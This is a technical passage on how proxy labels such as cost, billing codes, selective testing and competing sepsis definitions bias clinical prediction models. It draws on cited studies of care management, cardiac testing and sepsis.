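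None of the three labels measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme. A health system that uses any of them assumes that patients with the greatest need will benefit most, which the hotspotting trial gives reason to doubt.

### How an extra input can make a model worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding inputs can make a model worse when its label is a proxy. Developers often include every input they have because they expect useful information to improve the model and useless information to do no harm.

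Suppose we could measure each patient's need, defined as the cost of the care they ought to receive next year, and found it to be $2,000 per current illness. At every level of illness, half the patients live near a specialist clinic, and actual spending on each of them is $1,000 above their need. The other half live far away, and spending on each of them is $1,000 below their need.

A model trained on cost, with the number of illnesses as its only input, predicts $2,000 per illness. Its predictions match every patient's need but are off by $1,000 for every patient's cost. If the developers add distance from the clinic as an input, the model predicts cost exactly, but its predictions are then $1,000 off every patient's need. A patient with three illnesses who lives far away gets the same score, $5,000, as a patient with two illnesses who lives nearby. Any test against the cost label would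 favour the model that includes distance.

In this example, including distance improves the prediction of need only if equally ill patients near the clinic need over $1,000 more care than those far away, which is half the $2,000 difference in spending. If the gap in need is smaller, including distance makes the prediction worse.

The same rule holds more generally. Let *Y\** be the target, *Ỹ* the label, *X* the existing inputs and *Z* the extra one. Let *c* be the slope of the label on *Z* among patients with the same *X*, *b* the corresponding slope of the target, and *v* the variance of *Z* that remains once *X* is known. When the fitted prediction is linear in *Z*, the formula that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive for the change in mean squared error on the target reduces to

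error with *Z* − error without *Z* = *v* × *c* × (*c* − 2*b*).

If *c* is positive, adding *Z* increases the error whenever *b* is less than half of *c*. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues state a simpler sufficient condition for harm, which is that *b* is zero or has the opposite sign to *c*.

Their main example shows how opposite signs can arise. They simulated people whose arrests depended both on their behaviour and on how heavily police patrolled their neighbourhood, then trained models to predict future arrests from past ones. Adding the neighbourhood to a model always improved its prediction of arrests, but worsened its prediction of behaviour when neighbourhood had little effect on behaviour. Of two people with the same number of past arrests, the one in the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences there to build up the same record. That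 person is more likely to be arrested again but less likely to offend again.

Past spending can have the same role as past arrests. If two patients had the same medical bills last year, the one with easier access to care was probably less ill. A cost model that includes access as an input will predict higher bills for her than for the other patient, although her need is likely to be lower.

To test the idea on care management, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic dataset, released by Obermeyer's team, that imitates the original patient records. They trained two models to predict future cost. One had 150 inputs, including past costs and demographics, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. For each model, they counted the patients it would enrol who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more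 of these patients and more Black patients. Both models used the same flawed label, so choosing inputs carefully can partly compensate for such a label when a better one isn't available. The test does favour the smaller model somewhat, since inputs describing current illness are closely related to a target defined by next year's illness.

Extra inputs still help if the label differs from the target only by independent random noise, but it is hard to know when this is the case. Developers can calculate *c* from their data, but *b* depends on a target they haven't observed, so they have to reason from what they know about how the label was recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group of patients or, failing that, simulating it under a range of assumptions. They advise particular caution with inputs that have no direct bearing on a patient's risk.

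Race is a contentious example of such an input. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, trained a cost model on the same synthetic data, first without race and then with it. Without race, White patients at the 55th percentile went on to cost more than Black patients with the same score. Adding race, as a developer might do to correct this difference, made costs equal at that score but widened the gap in chronic conditions, so Black patients had to be even sicker than before to get the same score as White patients.

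Mhasawade and colleagues explain this with a causal definition of bias. When the target causes the proxy, as illness causes spending, the proxy is unbiased if it does not depend on group among people with the same value of the target. Cost is biased by this definition because spending differs between equally ill Black and White patients. A model that predicts cost as accurately as possible for each group will reproduce that difference. To detect this bias, they need at least one unbiased proxy, and they treat the count of chronic conditions as one. They leave open how to identify a biased proxy when no unbiased proxy is available.

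### Codes for the return of colorectal cancer

Using cost as the label understated the needs of Black patients, but a label based on use of care can also overstate risk, as happened with colorectal cancer. After surgery, doctors want to know how likely the cancer is to return so they can decide how closely to monitor the patient. Health records often lack a clear entry for recurrence, and reading every chart takes too long, so researchers infer it from diagnosis codes and patterns of treatment.

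Khor, Basu and colleagues (2022), in *Using Biased Proxy As Outcomes for Prediction Models*, compared a code-based label for recurrence with chart review in 175 patients. Overall, chart review confirmed 85% of coded recurrences and found no recurrence in 95% of patients whose codes indicated none. But it confirmed 90% of coded recurrences in non-Hispanic White patients, 82% in Black patients and only 73% in Hispanic patients.

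| | Five-year recurrence according to codes | According to chart review |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic White | 37% | 37% |
| Black | 55% | 43% |
| Hispanic | 57% | 41% |

On these figures, using the codes widened the gap between Hispanic and White patients from 4 percentage points to 20. Judging by the charts, this was partly because the codes sometimes counted a delayed first treatment as a recurrence. With only roughly 44 Hispanic and 19 Black patients, the size of the error in each group is very uncertain.

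The error makes a larger study by some of the same researchers harder to interpret. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) built models using data from 4,230 patients and a label that also relied on codes and use of care. They found that including race and ethnicity made the models fairer on several measures. At a 5% risk threshold, a model without race and ethnicity missed 12.0% of recurrences in Hispanic patients, while a model that included them missed 9.2%. Calibration for Black patients also improved.

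This result may not contradict what Mhasawade and colleagues found with cost. Both studies found that adding race improved agreement with the label, but only Mhasawade and colleagues had a second measure to check it against. If codes overstate recurrence in Hispanic and Black patients, a model that includes race can partly learn the overstatement. Some of the difference in risk is probably real, since chart review also found somewhat more recurrence in both groups. The 2023 paper acknowledges that errors in the label could affect its results in an unknown direction. These models have not been tested against charts, so their improved fairness has been shown only for recurrence as recorded in the codes.

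### Asking patients about knee pain

Cost and treatment codes both depend on what the health system did for a patient. Researchers can avoid this by asking the patient, as a team including two researchers from the 2019 care-management study did in work published in 2021. They wanted to understand why Black patients with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than others whose X-rays look similar. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for instance from stress or social isolation, or radiologists' grades may miss real damage in the knee. The usual grading system is decades old, and its developers worked with White British populations.

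The team trained a neural network to predict each patient's own pain score from the X-ray. A conventional model would have learned to reproduce the radiologists' grades, and so would have missed whatever the radiologists miss. The team had 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients and kept 1,295 of those patients for testing.

Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of other patients. Among knees that radiologists gave the same grade, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of the original gap. Among knees that the model gave the same score, the gap was 6.1 points, so the model's score accounted for 43%. This suggests that much of the extra pain has a cause that is visible on an X-ray but that standard grading overlooks.

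Using only X-rays as input mattered because reported pain reflects both the knee and the rest of a person's life, and a model given only an X-ray can learn only what the image shows. An X-ray might also indirectly show a patient's race, in which case the model could have predicted pain by inferring race. The researchers checked for this and found that the model also predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did within racial groups. The mix of patients in the training data also affected the results. A model trained without any Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for models trained on equally large but diverse sets of patients.

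The model explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, against 10% for the grade, and the researchers could not say which features of the image it relied on. They also simulated a rule that considers patients for knee replacement if they have severe pain and severe disease on X-ray. When they judged disease severity by the model's score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. The researchers call this analysis speculative, and they have not shown that the additional patients would do well after surgery.

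Patients' reports can be worth the trouble of collecting for use as labels. The pain scores came from a publicly funded research study, and most hospitals would have to run a survey to get them. But a few thousand patients were enough to train a useful model, and claims databases can cover millions of people without recording their pain.

### What a count of diagnoses leaves out

The number of chronic conditions is closer to need than cost is, but it is still a proxy. A simple count gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure. It is also a poor measure of whether patients can manage at home. A patient with one disabling illness scores lower than a patient with three that are under control. Counting only conditions that flared up during the year, as in the 2019 experiment, partly solves this last problem.

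The count also depends on contact with doctors, since an illness that nobody tests for gets no code. In the 2019 data, Black patients had more emergency visits than White patients but fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year against 4.94), despite being sicker. If doctors missed more illness in Black patients as a result, the true gap at the 97th percentile was larger than the recorded 4.8 against 3.8. The blood tests and blood pressure readings support the finding without relying on diagnosis codes, but they too exist only for patients who were tested.

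Developers also cannot assume that a label based on diagnoses is fairer than one based on cost in every setting. In *Bias in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Park, Singh and colleagues studied patients with opioid use disorder who had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. They imagined a clinic that could not offer medication to everyone and wanted to find the patients at greatest risk. They tried four labels: total cost, the cost of emergency room visits, the cost of emergency psychiatric admissions, and psychiatric diagnoses. The first two picked out older and sicker patients than the others. Two of the four labels would have favoured White patients and the other two Black patients. Park and colleagues could not establish which label was right because they had no better measure of risk to compare them with.

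### Combining labels

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then worked together to replace the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

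This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity, because the label was the main thing that changed, but weaker evidence that the new index measures need well. The researchers judged the index by chronic conditions, and health was one of its components, so some improvement was to be expected. They described the index as a first step and planned to work unpaid with the manufacturer on a broader measure of health, which they hoped to include in a future version of the product.

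A combined label also requires someone to choose the weights. In its simplest form, an index might be

index = *w* × cost + (1 − *w*) × chronic conditions,

with both parts on a common scale. A weight of 1 gives the original cost label and a weight of 0 a pure measure of illness. Data cannot determine *w*, because it expresses how much a health system values saving money compared with treating illness. That makes it part of the decision statement, and the people responsible for the programme should set it openly. Combining labels also won't remove an error that they share. If a group of patients has trouble getting appointments, both its costs and its diagnoses will be too low, and so will any weighted average of the two.

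Labels can also be combined by applying them in turn. In the third row of the table on enrolment, patients were grouped into bands by cost score, and those with the most predicted illness were chosen from each band. This brought the Black share to 26.9% without changing how many patients came from each band. However, ranking everyone by predicted illness found more of the chronic illness, and patients chosen that way also accounted for more of the total cost (6.7% against 4.4%). A health system that keeps its existing score for administrative reasons could still gain a lot from the two-step method.

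Developers can also treat need as unobserved and model how each record arises from it. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) proposes statistical models that include prior knowledge about the measurement process, such as how much less a health system spends on one group at the same level of illness. The approach improves accuracy and can reduce disparities when that knowledge is good. Developers with poor prior knowledge can vary their assumptions and see how much the predictions change. If plausible assumptions lead to very different lists of patients, the records do not contain enough information to determine who needs help most, and the hospital will have to collect better data.

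## Labels that exist only for patients who were tested

Diagnosis codes tracked need more closely than cost did in the care-management study, but a disease is coded only if the patient seeks care, a clinician suspects the disease, someone does the test, and someone enters the code. If any step is missed and the developers treat the missing code as a 0, the model is trained on a patient with the disease as if they didn't have it.

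Losses at these four steps compound. If 90% of people with a disease get through each step, about 66% end up with a code, but if 75% get through each step, only about 32% do. Fairly modest differences in access, suspicion, testing and coding can therefore halve the recorded rate of a disease in one group compared with another.

A woman with chest pain may have no code for a blocked artery because her arteries are healthy. Or she may have a blockage that is missing from the data because she stayed at home, saw a doctor who blamed acid reflux, had a test that missed it, or went to a hospital whose records the developers don't have. These cases look the same in the data but need different remedies. For example, more testing in the emergency department won't find a patient who never went there.

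### Predictors of a recorded stroke

A stroke is recorded only if the patient seeks care and a doctor tests for it and diagnoses it. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) show how this affects a model that predicts recorded stroke. Its top predictors included accidental injury, a benign breast lump, colonoscopy and sinusitis.

None of these is a plausible cause of stroke. They are more common in the records of people who go to the doctor readily, and doctors are more likely to diagnose a stroke if such people have one. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) interprets the predictors in the same way and warns that such a model could put people with poor access to care at a disadvantage. But the list doesn't show how much of the model's accuracy came from use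 of care. Colonoscopy is also a sign of age, and some accidental injuries are falls in frail people.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer stress that health data mismeasure the inputs as well as the outcome. Someone who rarely sees a doctor has few recorded risk factors and is also less likely to have a stroke recorded. A model can therefore learn to predict low stroke risk for people with nearly empty records.

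### Equal illness, unequal testing

A hypothetical town has 1,000 adults in the north and 1,000 in the south, and 100 people in each half have a certain disease. Doctors test 80 of the people with the disease in the north and 40 of those in the south. The test is never wrong, and the hospital counts untested people as healthy.

| | True cases | Cases with a positive label | Risk according to the label | True risk |
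|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | 80 | 8% | 10% |
| South | 100 | 40 | 4% | 10% |

A model perfectly calibrated to the label predicts half the risk for people in the south as for people in the north. If location is the model's only input and the hospital offers follow-up to anyone with a predicted risk above 5%, everyone in the north and nobody in the south will be offered it. The label is correct for 98% of people in the north and 94% in the south, a difference that a developer could easily dismiss. If the hospital also uses the score to decide whom to test, people in the south will get even fewer tests, and future labels will record even less disease there.

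Trenton Chang, Michael Sjoding and Jenna Wiens named this problem "disparate censorship" in 2022. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) cites their work as showing that differences in testing can bias training labels and create disparities between groups. Adebamowo and colleagues use it as an example of a label that may record undertesting rather than disease.

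Leaving out untested patients doesn't solve the problem. Suppose doctors tested 400 people in the north, including the 80 cases, but only 100 in the south, including the 40 cases. Among tested people, the disease rate is 20% in the north and 40% in the south, because doctors in the south tested only people who seemed very likely to have the disease. A model trained on these people would predict twice as high a risk in the south as in the north.

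### What doctors knew about untested patients

In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022), Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied testing for heart attacks at a large American hospital. The definitive test is cardiac catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries of the heart and injects dye to look for a blockage. Some patients first have a stress test, which monitors the heart while it works harder.

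The data covered 246,265 emergency visits between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered one of the two tests after 3% of visits. The researchers trained a model on information available at the start of each visit to predict whether a tested patient would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. They counted a test as positive if the patient received either treatment in that time, and 14.6% of tests were positive.

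The held-out data contained 266 positive tests. If the model's predictions were right, testing the high-risk patients whom doctors hadn't tested would have found another 2,738. The researchers considered this implausible, since doctors often had a good reason not to test, based on information the model lacked, such as how a patient looked and what the electrocardiogram (ECG) showed. Adding ECGs to the model lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of the patients who had one on file, including all the highest-risk untested patients.

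Doctors did miss some patients, however. Over the next 30 days, 1.1% of untested patients were diagnosed with heart damage, had a dangerous heart rhythm or died. That is below the 2% threshold at which widely used clinical rules call for doctors to consider testing. But among the 0.15% of untested patients with the highest predicted risk, 15.6% had one of these outcomes.

Among the untested patients in the highest-risk quarter of the model's scale, 27% had no ECG, and 4.3% of those without one had an adverse event within 30 days. Doctors who recognised the danger would have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless, even if they judged the patient too frail for invasive treatment. So some patients went untested because a doctor had correctly ruled out a heart attack, and others because nobody had considered one.

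### How selective testing can reverse a ranking

The emergency department model overestimated the risk of untested patients, but the untested patients it ranked higher did have more adverse events. Schubert and colleagues show that a model trained on tested patients can also rank untested patients in the wrong order. They studied acute coronary syndrome (ACS), a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. Some forms of ACS change the ECG in characteristic ways, but others, such as unstable angina, can leave it normal.

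They call a target recoverable if the model's inputs contain enough information to infer it. Suppose *Y* is the disease, made up of a detectable form *R*, which shows on the ECG, and a hidden form *U*, which doesn't:

*Y* = *R* or *U*.

Let *X* be the ECG, and let *S* be 1 if doctors test the patient and 0 otherwise. The probability of the hidden form is *π* for every ECG. A model trained on tested patients estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *S* = 1), but doctors deciding about untested patients need P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *S* = 0).

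These two probabilities differ when something outside the ECG, such as a worrying symptom or blood test, leads doctors to test people with the hidden form. For patients with a given ECG, let *a* be the chance that doctors test someone with the hidden form and *b* the chance that they test someone without it. By Bayes' rule,

odds of *U* among tested patients = *π*/(1 − *π*) × *a*/*b*

odds of *U* among untested patients = *π*/(1 − *π*) × (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*).

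If *a* is greater than *b*, hidden disease is more common among tested patients than in the population, and less common among untested patients. The ratio *a*/*b* can be especially large for patients with normal ECGs, because doctors rarely test them unless something else is worrying.

The table below uses invented numbers to show the effect. The last two rows add the detectable form, which affects 5% of people with a normal ECG and 40% of those with an abnormal one, whether or not they were tested.

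| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with hidden disease | 100 | 100 |
| Hidden disease among tested patients | 80 of 125 (64%) | 95 of 905 (10%) |
| Hidden disease among untested patients | 20 of 875 (2%) | 5 of 95 (5%) |
| Either form among tested patients | 69% | 50% |
| Either form among untested patients | 7% | 45% |

A model that learned these risks perfectly from tested patients would assign a higher risk to patients with a normal ECG than to those with an abnormal one. But doctors would use the model on untested patients, and among them an abnormal ECG means higher risk.

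More generally, let *r* be the chance of detectable disease and *u* the chance of hidden disease among tested patients. The ranking of a normal ECG *L* and an abnormal ECG *H* reverses when

*u*(*L*) − *u*(*H*) > *r*(*H*) − *r*(*L*).

In the table, the left side is about 54 percentage points and the right side is 35. Statisticians call this collider bias. The ECG and hidden disease are unrelated in the whole population, but both affect who gets tested, so they become related among the people tested.

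Schubert and colleagues then simulated this. A single number represented how abnormal the ECG looked, and the chance of detectable disease rose with it from 5% to 35%. Doctors could also see a clinical sign that was not among the model's inputs. The sign was present in 90% of people with hidden disease and 10% of everyone else. The researchers varied testing from random to fully targeted. In the fully targeted version, doctors used the sign and the ECG to decide whom to test.

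When 70% of cases were hidden, the model's AUROC among untested patients fell below 0.5 about 60% of the way from random to fully targeted testing, and reached 0.38 when testing was fully targeted. With fully targeted testing, it fell below 0.5 once roughly 35 to 40% of cases were hidden. A score for detectable disease alone stayed above 0.5 throughout. The researchers calculated the scores from the simulation's known probabilities, so a shortage of data or a badly fitted model can't explain the drop below 0.5. The drop required both selective testing and hidden disease.

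### Results from real ECGs

Schubert and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice with three ECG foundation models, which are large networks already trained on many ECGs. They trained the models further on emergency patients who had undergone catheterisation, using stent placement or bypass surgery within ten days as the label. The models' AUROCs for that label ranged from 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterised patients.

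Untested patients had no such label, so the researchers checked whether these patients had a major adverse cardiac event within 30 days. The three AUROCs for this outcome ranged from 0.381 to 0.478, which means that patients who had an event tended to have lower scores than those who didn't.

The researchers also trained models on a dataset from Chongqing, China. All 18,909 patients in it had undergone coronary artery imaging, and doctors had recorded which form of ACS, if any, each patient had. The researchers used the same training method for each form and then tested the models on the American emergency patients. In the table, STEMI is a heart attack with a characteristic change in one segment of the ECG, and NSTEMI is a heart attack without that change.

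| Label used for training | AUROC for that label in Chongqing | AUROC for stent or bypass, catheterised patients | AUROC for 30-day events, untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute artery occlusion | 0.866 | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| STEMI | 0.908 | 0.638 | 0.693 |
| NSTEMI | 0.737 | 0.626 | 0.680 |
| Any ACS | 0.648 | 0.687 | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.486 | 0.310 |

A developer who evaluated these models only on catheterised patients would have chosen the model for any ACS. That model was almost useless among untested patients, because those with the highest scores and those with the lowest scores both had many events. For the occlusion model, the share of untested patients with an event rose from 2.7% in the lowest tenth of scores to 30.5% in the highest. For the unstable angina model, the share fell from 34.3% in the lowest tenth to 5.7% in the highest.

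Part of this pattern has a simpler explanation than target recoverability, which is the one Schubert and colleagues give. Unstable angina by definition involves no detectable death of heart muscle, so a model trained to recognise it can learn to give low scores to ECGs that show a heart attack, even though people with such ECGs are likely to have adverse events. Among catheterised patients, the unstable angina model also tended to give lower scores to those who had 30-day events than to those who didn't (AUROC 0.402), so selective testing can't be the whole reason for its failure. The NSTEMI result fits this explanation too. NSTEMI did nearly as well as STEMI, although the researchers had named it alongside unstable angina as a form that the ECG might not show clearly.

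This explanation doesn't apply to the three foundation models, because their training counted heart attacks treated with a stent as positives. Frailty might partly explain their reversal. Doctors may avoid catheterising patients who are gravely ill with something else, and 4.6% of the untested visits were followed by death within 30 days. If these patients' ECGs look unlike those of people who get stents, the models will give low scores to people at high risk of death, even if none of them has ACS. The dataset's standard exclusions remove some patients with existing illnesses, but probably not all of them.

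The substitute outcome can therefore show that a model gives low scores to untested patients who later do badly, which is reason enough not to use the model to find patients in danger. But the outcome can't show which untested patients had ACS because, as Schubert and colleagues acknowledge, some missed cases cause no event within 30 days and some events have other causes. They got similar results with deaths alone and with events confirmed by troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, but these outcomes can also have causes other than missed ACS.

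### Outcomes recorded at another hospital

A hospital can also miss an outcome that another provider diagnosed correctly, as with the invented patient E, who went to a hospital across town. *Outcome Observability in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Prediction Models* (Yan, 2025) uses "observability" to mean the degree to which a health record captures what truly happened to a patient. An ordinary missing value shows up as a gap, but a readmission elsewhere is recorded as a 0, the same as no readmission. Most of the errors are therefore positive cases recorded as negative.

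The share of outcomes that a hospital records can differ between groups. Suppose 20% of local patients and 20% of distant patients are readmitted somewhere, but the hospital records 90% of the local patients' readmissions and only 60% of the distant patients'. The recorded readmission rates will be 18% for local patients and 12% for distant patients. If the hospital uses a model trained on these records to offer follow-up after discharge, distant patients will get less help than local patients with the same risk.

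Wang and colleagues' checklist for prediction models covers this problem with a question about whether the developers measured the target in the same way across groups and settings. They applied the checklist to four widely used readmission models and found no validation study that compared performance between Black and White patients. Such a comparison would still not reveal the problem if it used the same incomplete records.

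### Models that predict the next entry in the record

In 2025 and 2026, developers also trained models that have no single label. They turn each patient's record into a sequence of diagnoses, test results, prescriptions and other entries, and train a model to predict each entry from those before it, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. To estimate a patient's risk of stroke, they can have the model generate many continuations of the record and count how many contain a stroke code.

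Such a model learns to predict what someone recorded, so in the invented town it would generate the disease's code for 8% of people in the north and 4% in the south. More records from the same town would make these figures more precise but no closer to 10%.

These models also predict which tests doctors will order, but separating the chance of a test from the chance of a positive result wouldn't solve the problem. The chance of a positive result would still be the risk among people whom doctors choose to test, which is what caused the ECG models' errors. Training on a very large dataset first doesn't remove the problem either. One of the three ECG foundation models was built on more than ten million recordings, and it still ranked untested patients the wrong way round after further training on selective labels.

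### Remedies and their assumptions

The most direct remedy is to test people regardless of how ill they seem. A hospital could test everyone in a defined group, or a random sample of the patients doctors would not normally test. This assumes that people will accept the test and that its harms are small enough to justify it. That is reasonable for many blood tests, but catheterisation is much harder to justify because it can cause kidney failure, arterial damage or stroke. Random samples also contain few cases of rare diseases. If 1% of untested patients have the disease, testing 1,000 of them will find about ten cases.

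Ordinary variation in care can sometimes replace a randomised trial. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the fact that staff test more patients on some emergency department shifts than on others. Among patients with high predicted risk, more testing was associated with 34.7% fewer deaths and 41.9% fewer heart attacks and abnormal heart rhythms over the next year. They found no such benefit for patients on average. The method assumes that similar patients arrive on high-testing and low-testing shifts and that the shifts don't differ in other ways that affect health. Recorded patient characteristics were mostly balanced across shifts, but no data can fully confirm the second assumption.

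Linked records can recover outcomes from other hospitals, insurers or death registries, but only if someone made and recorded the diagnosis and the linkage matches the right people. Where linkage isn't possible, Yan proposes estimating how many outcomes are missing. The method reweights an outside dataset with complete outcomes, such as insurance claims, so that its patients resemble the hospital's. If the reweighted claims give a readmission rate of 15% and the hospital's own records show 12%, the hospital's records include about four in five readmissions. This assumes that the characteristics used for weighting capture the relevant differences between the two groups of patients. The method estimates rates for groups, so it doesn't correct any individual patient's label.

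Downstream outcomes, such as death or a later heart attack, exist for untested patients too. They reveal missed disease only if untreated disease causes such events fairly soon and other causes don't produce the same pattern. The hospital also has to learn of the events. In the emergency department study, the researchers identified deaths from outside records but could count other events only if the patient returned to the same health system, so the true rates of those events may have been higher.

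Weighting gives more influence in training to tested patients who resemble untested ones. If *e* is a patient's estimated chance of getting the test, the weight is (1 − *e*)/*e*. Schubert and colleagues tried this in their simulation, with fully targeted testing and 70% of cases hidden. The AUROC among untested patients was 0.378 both without weights and with weights calculated from the ECG alone. It rose to 0.638 when the weights were also based on the clinical sign that doctors had seen, even though the final model received only the ECG. Weighting therefore assumes that the developers know everything that influenced both testing and disease, and hospitals seldom record all of that.

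Modelers who choose a narrower target need to know less about why doctors ordered tests. In the same simulation, a model trained without weights on detectable disease alone also reached 0.638. Its predicted probabilities were less accurate than those of the model with the full weights, because they left out hidden disease. This approach requires labels that distinguish the detectable form from the rest, as those in the Chongqing data did. Doctors also can't use a low score from the occlusion model to rule out ACS, because someone with unstable angina and a normal ECG can get a low score and still need treatment.

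If the decision concerns the whole disease, developers can add inputs that reveal the hidden form, such as symptoms and blood tests for ACS. Schubert and colleagues expect the same choice to arise in breast cancer. An early form called ductal carcinoma in situ often appears on a mammogram as tiny calcium deposits. Invasive lobular cancer can be invisible on a mammogram and be found through other imaging or a physical examination. A model trained on mammograms with biopsy results as the label would learn from both, although many of the lobular cancers may not be visible in the images.

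## Defining the event and its onset in sepsis and deterioration models

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Unlike a blocked artery or breast cancer, it has no test that usually settles the diagnosis. Clinicians recognise it from a combination of signs, each of which can have another cause. For example, pain can cause a fast pulse, and a drug can make the kidneys fail. Developers who want a label for sepsis therefore need a rule for deciding from such signs whether a patient had it. They also need a rule for when it began, because the model is supposed to give early warning.

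### Four ways to count sepsis

Most researchers and model developers use Sepsis-3, a 2016 international consensus definition that requires a suspected infection and new organ dysfunction. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, count an infection as suspected if clinicians ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, the first between 72 hours before the culture order and 24 hours after it. Organ dysfunction means a rise of two or more points on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a score for how badly the main organs are working, between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it.

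US hospitals report the quality of their sepsis care to Medicare under the SEP-1 measure. Researchers who turn it into a computer rule look for a failing organ and at least two signs of inflammation throughout the body, such as fever or a fast pulse. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) required the organ failure and the signs of inflammation to occur within six hours of each other.

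The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed a third definition, the Adult Sepsis Event, to track sepsis nationally. It counts patients who had a culture, a sustained course of antibiotics and organ dysfunction at about the same time. The longer course is meant to exclude patients whose doctors suspected an infection but soon changed their minds.

Billing codes are the easiest labels to extract, but they make it hardest to determine when sepsis began, because coders assign them to the whole hospital stay. A code for sepsis doesn't show whether it began on the first day or the ninth. Developers who use codes have to take the time of onset from something else, such as the first antibiotic.

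In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) compared the first three definitions on the same patients. They ran one model during 198,494 encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays) in a nine-hospital health system, without showing its scores to clinicians.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | CDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | First qualifying culture or antibiotic | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | First qualifying culture, antibiotic or organ dysfunction |
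| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Model's AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Median warning before onset | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

Based on the totals alone, at most 41% of the Sepsis-3 cases could also have met SEP-1, and at most 67% could have met the CDC definition. The true overlap may be much smaller. Among patients sent home from the emergency department, 374 encounters met Sepsis-3, 44 met SEP-1 and 6 met the CDC definition. Among patients admitted after an operation, similar numbers met Sepsis-3 and the CDC definition (210 and 199), but 55 met SEP-1.

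The patients who meet each definition also differ in how ill they are. In-hospital mortality was 21.9% under SEP-1 and 18.7% under the CDC definition. It was lower under Sepsis-3, though the paper reports 14.2% and the count printed beside it gives 8.9%.

The hospitals trained the model on Sepsis-3, but it ranked patients best when evaluated against SEP-1, probably because SEP-1 relies mostly on vital signs and laboratory values, which are also among the model's inputs. Precision, the share of flagged encounters that had sepsis, was highest under Sepsis-3. But precision tends to rise when a condition is more common, and there were about two and a half times as many cases under Sepsis-3 as under SEP-1. A sepsis model's AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

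Naming a standard definition such as Sepsis-3 does not always make a label clear, because projects can apply the same definition differently. *Rare Event Early Detection* (Jin, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known projects that used Sepsis-3 on intensive care data. AI Clinician counted a SOFA score above 2 as organ dysfunction and accepted cultures from any part of the body. A public competition run by PhysioNet required the score to rise by 2 and put more weight on blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics. A patient with long-standing kidney disease might meet AI Clinician's rule on arrival without any new organ failure. According to Jin and colleagues, AI Clinician's version picks out a larger and less ill group with more false cases.

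Both versions work poorly for people with severe injuries, because the injury itself causes inflammation and organ dysfunction, and surgeons often give antibiotics to prevent an infection rather than treat one. Jin and colleagues built a separate label for these patients. They counted only blood cultures, which doctors usually take when they suspect an infection throughout the body, and ignored any from the first 72 hours to exclude infections acquired before admission. They labeled each day of the stay by whether sepsis began that day, since intensive care teams make most of their plans on morning rounds. This fits the label to the decision but makes positive cases very rare.

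### When does sepsis begin?

The Sepsis-3 definition combines events that can happen hours apart, so researchers can date sepsis onset in several ways. Suppose a doctor orders a culture at 10:00 and gives antibiotics at 11:00, and the patient's SOFA score rises at 15:00. Dutta and colleagues would date the onset to 10:00, the time of the earliest qualifying order. Wong and colleagues use the first time a patient meets the criteria, which would be 15:00 if the criteria are read strictly. An alert at noon would therefore come two hours after onset under the first definition but three hours before it under the second.

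Neither onset time necessarily marks when treatment should start. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres case descriptions drawn from eight patients with sepsis. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset, so a model that predicted this onset perfectly and prompted treatment at that time would prompt it later than they recommended.

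The gap may be smaller on a real ward, because every case in the survey was sepsis, and someone reading a short description for a study is likely to look harder for a diagnosis than someone with twenty other patients. But in 84.8% of the real sepsis cases that Kamran and colleagues studied, the records also showed the first sign of a treatment plan before the patient met the criteria.

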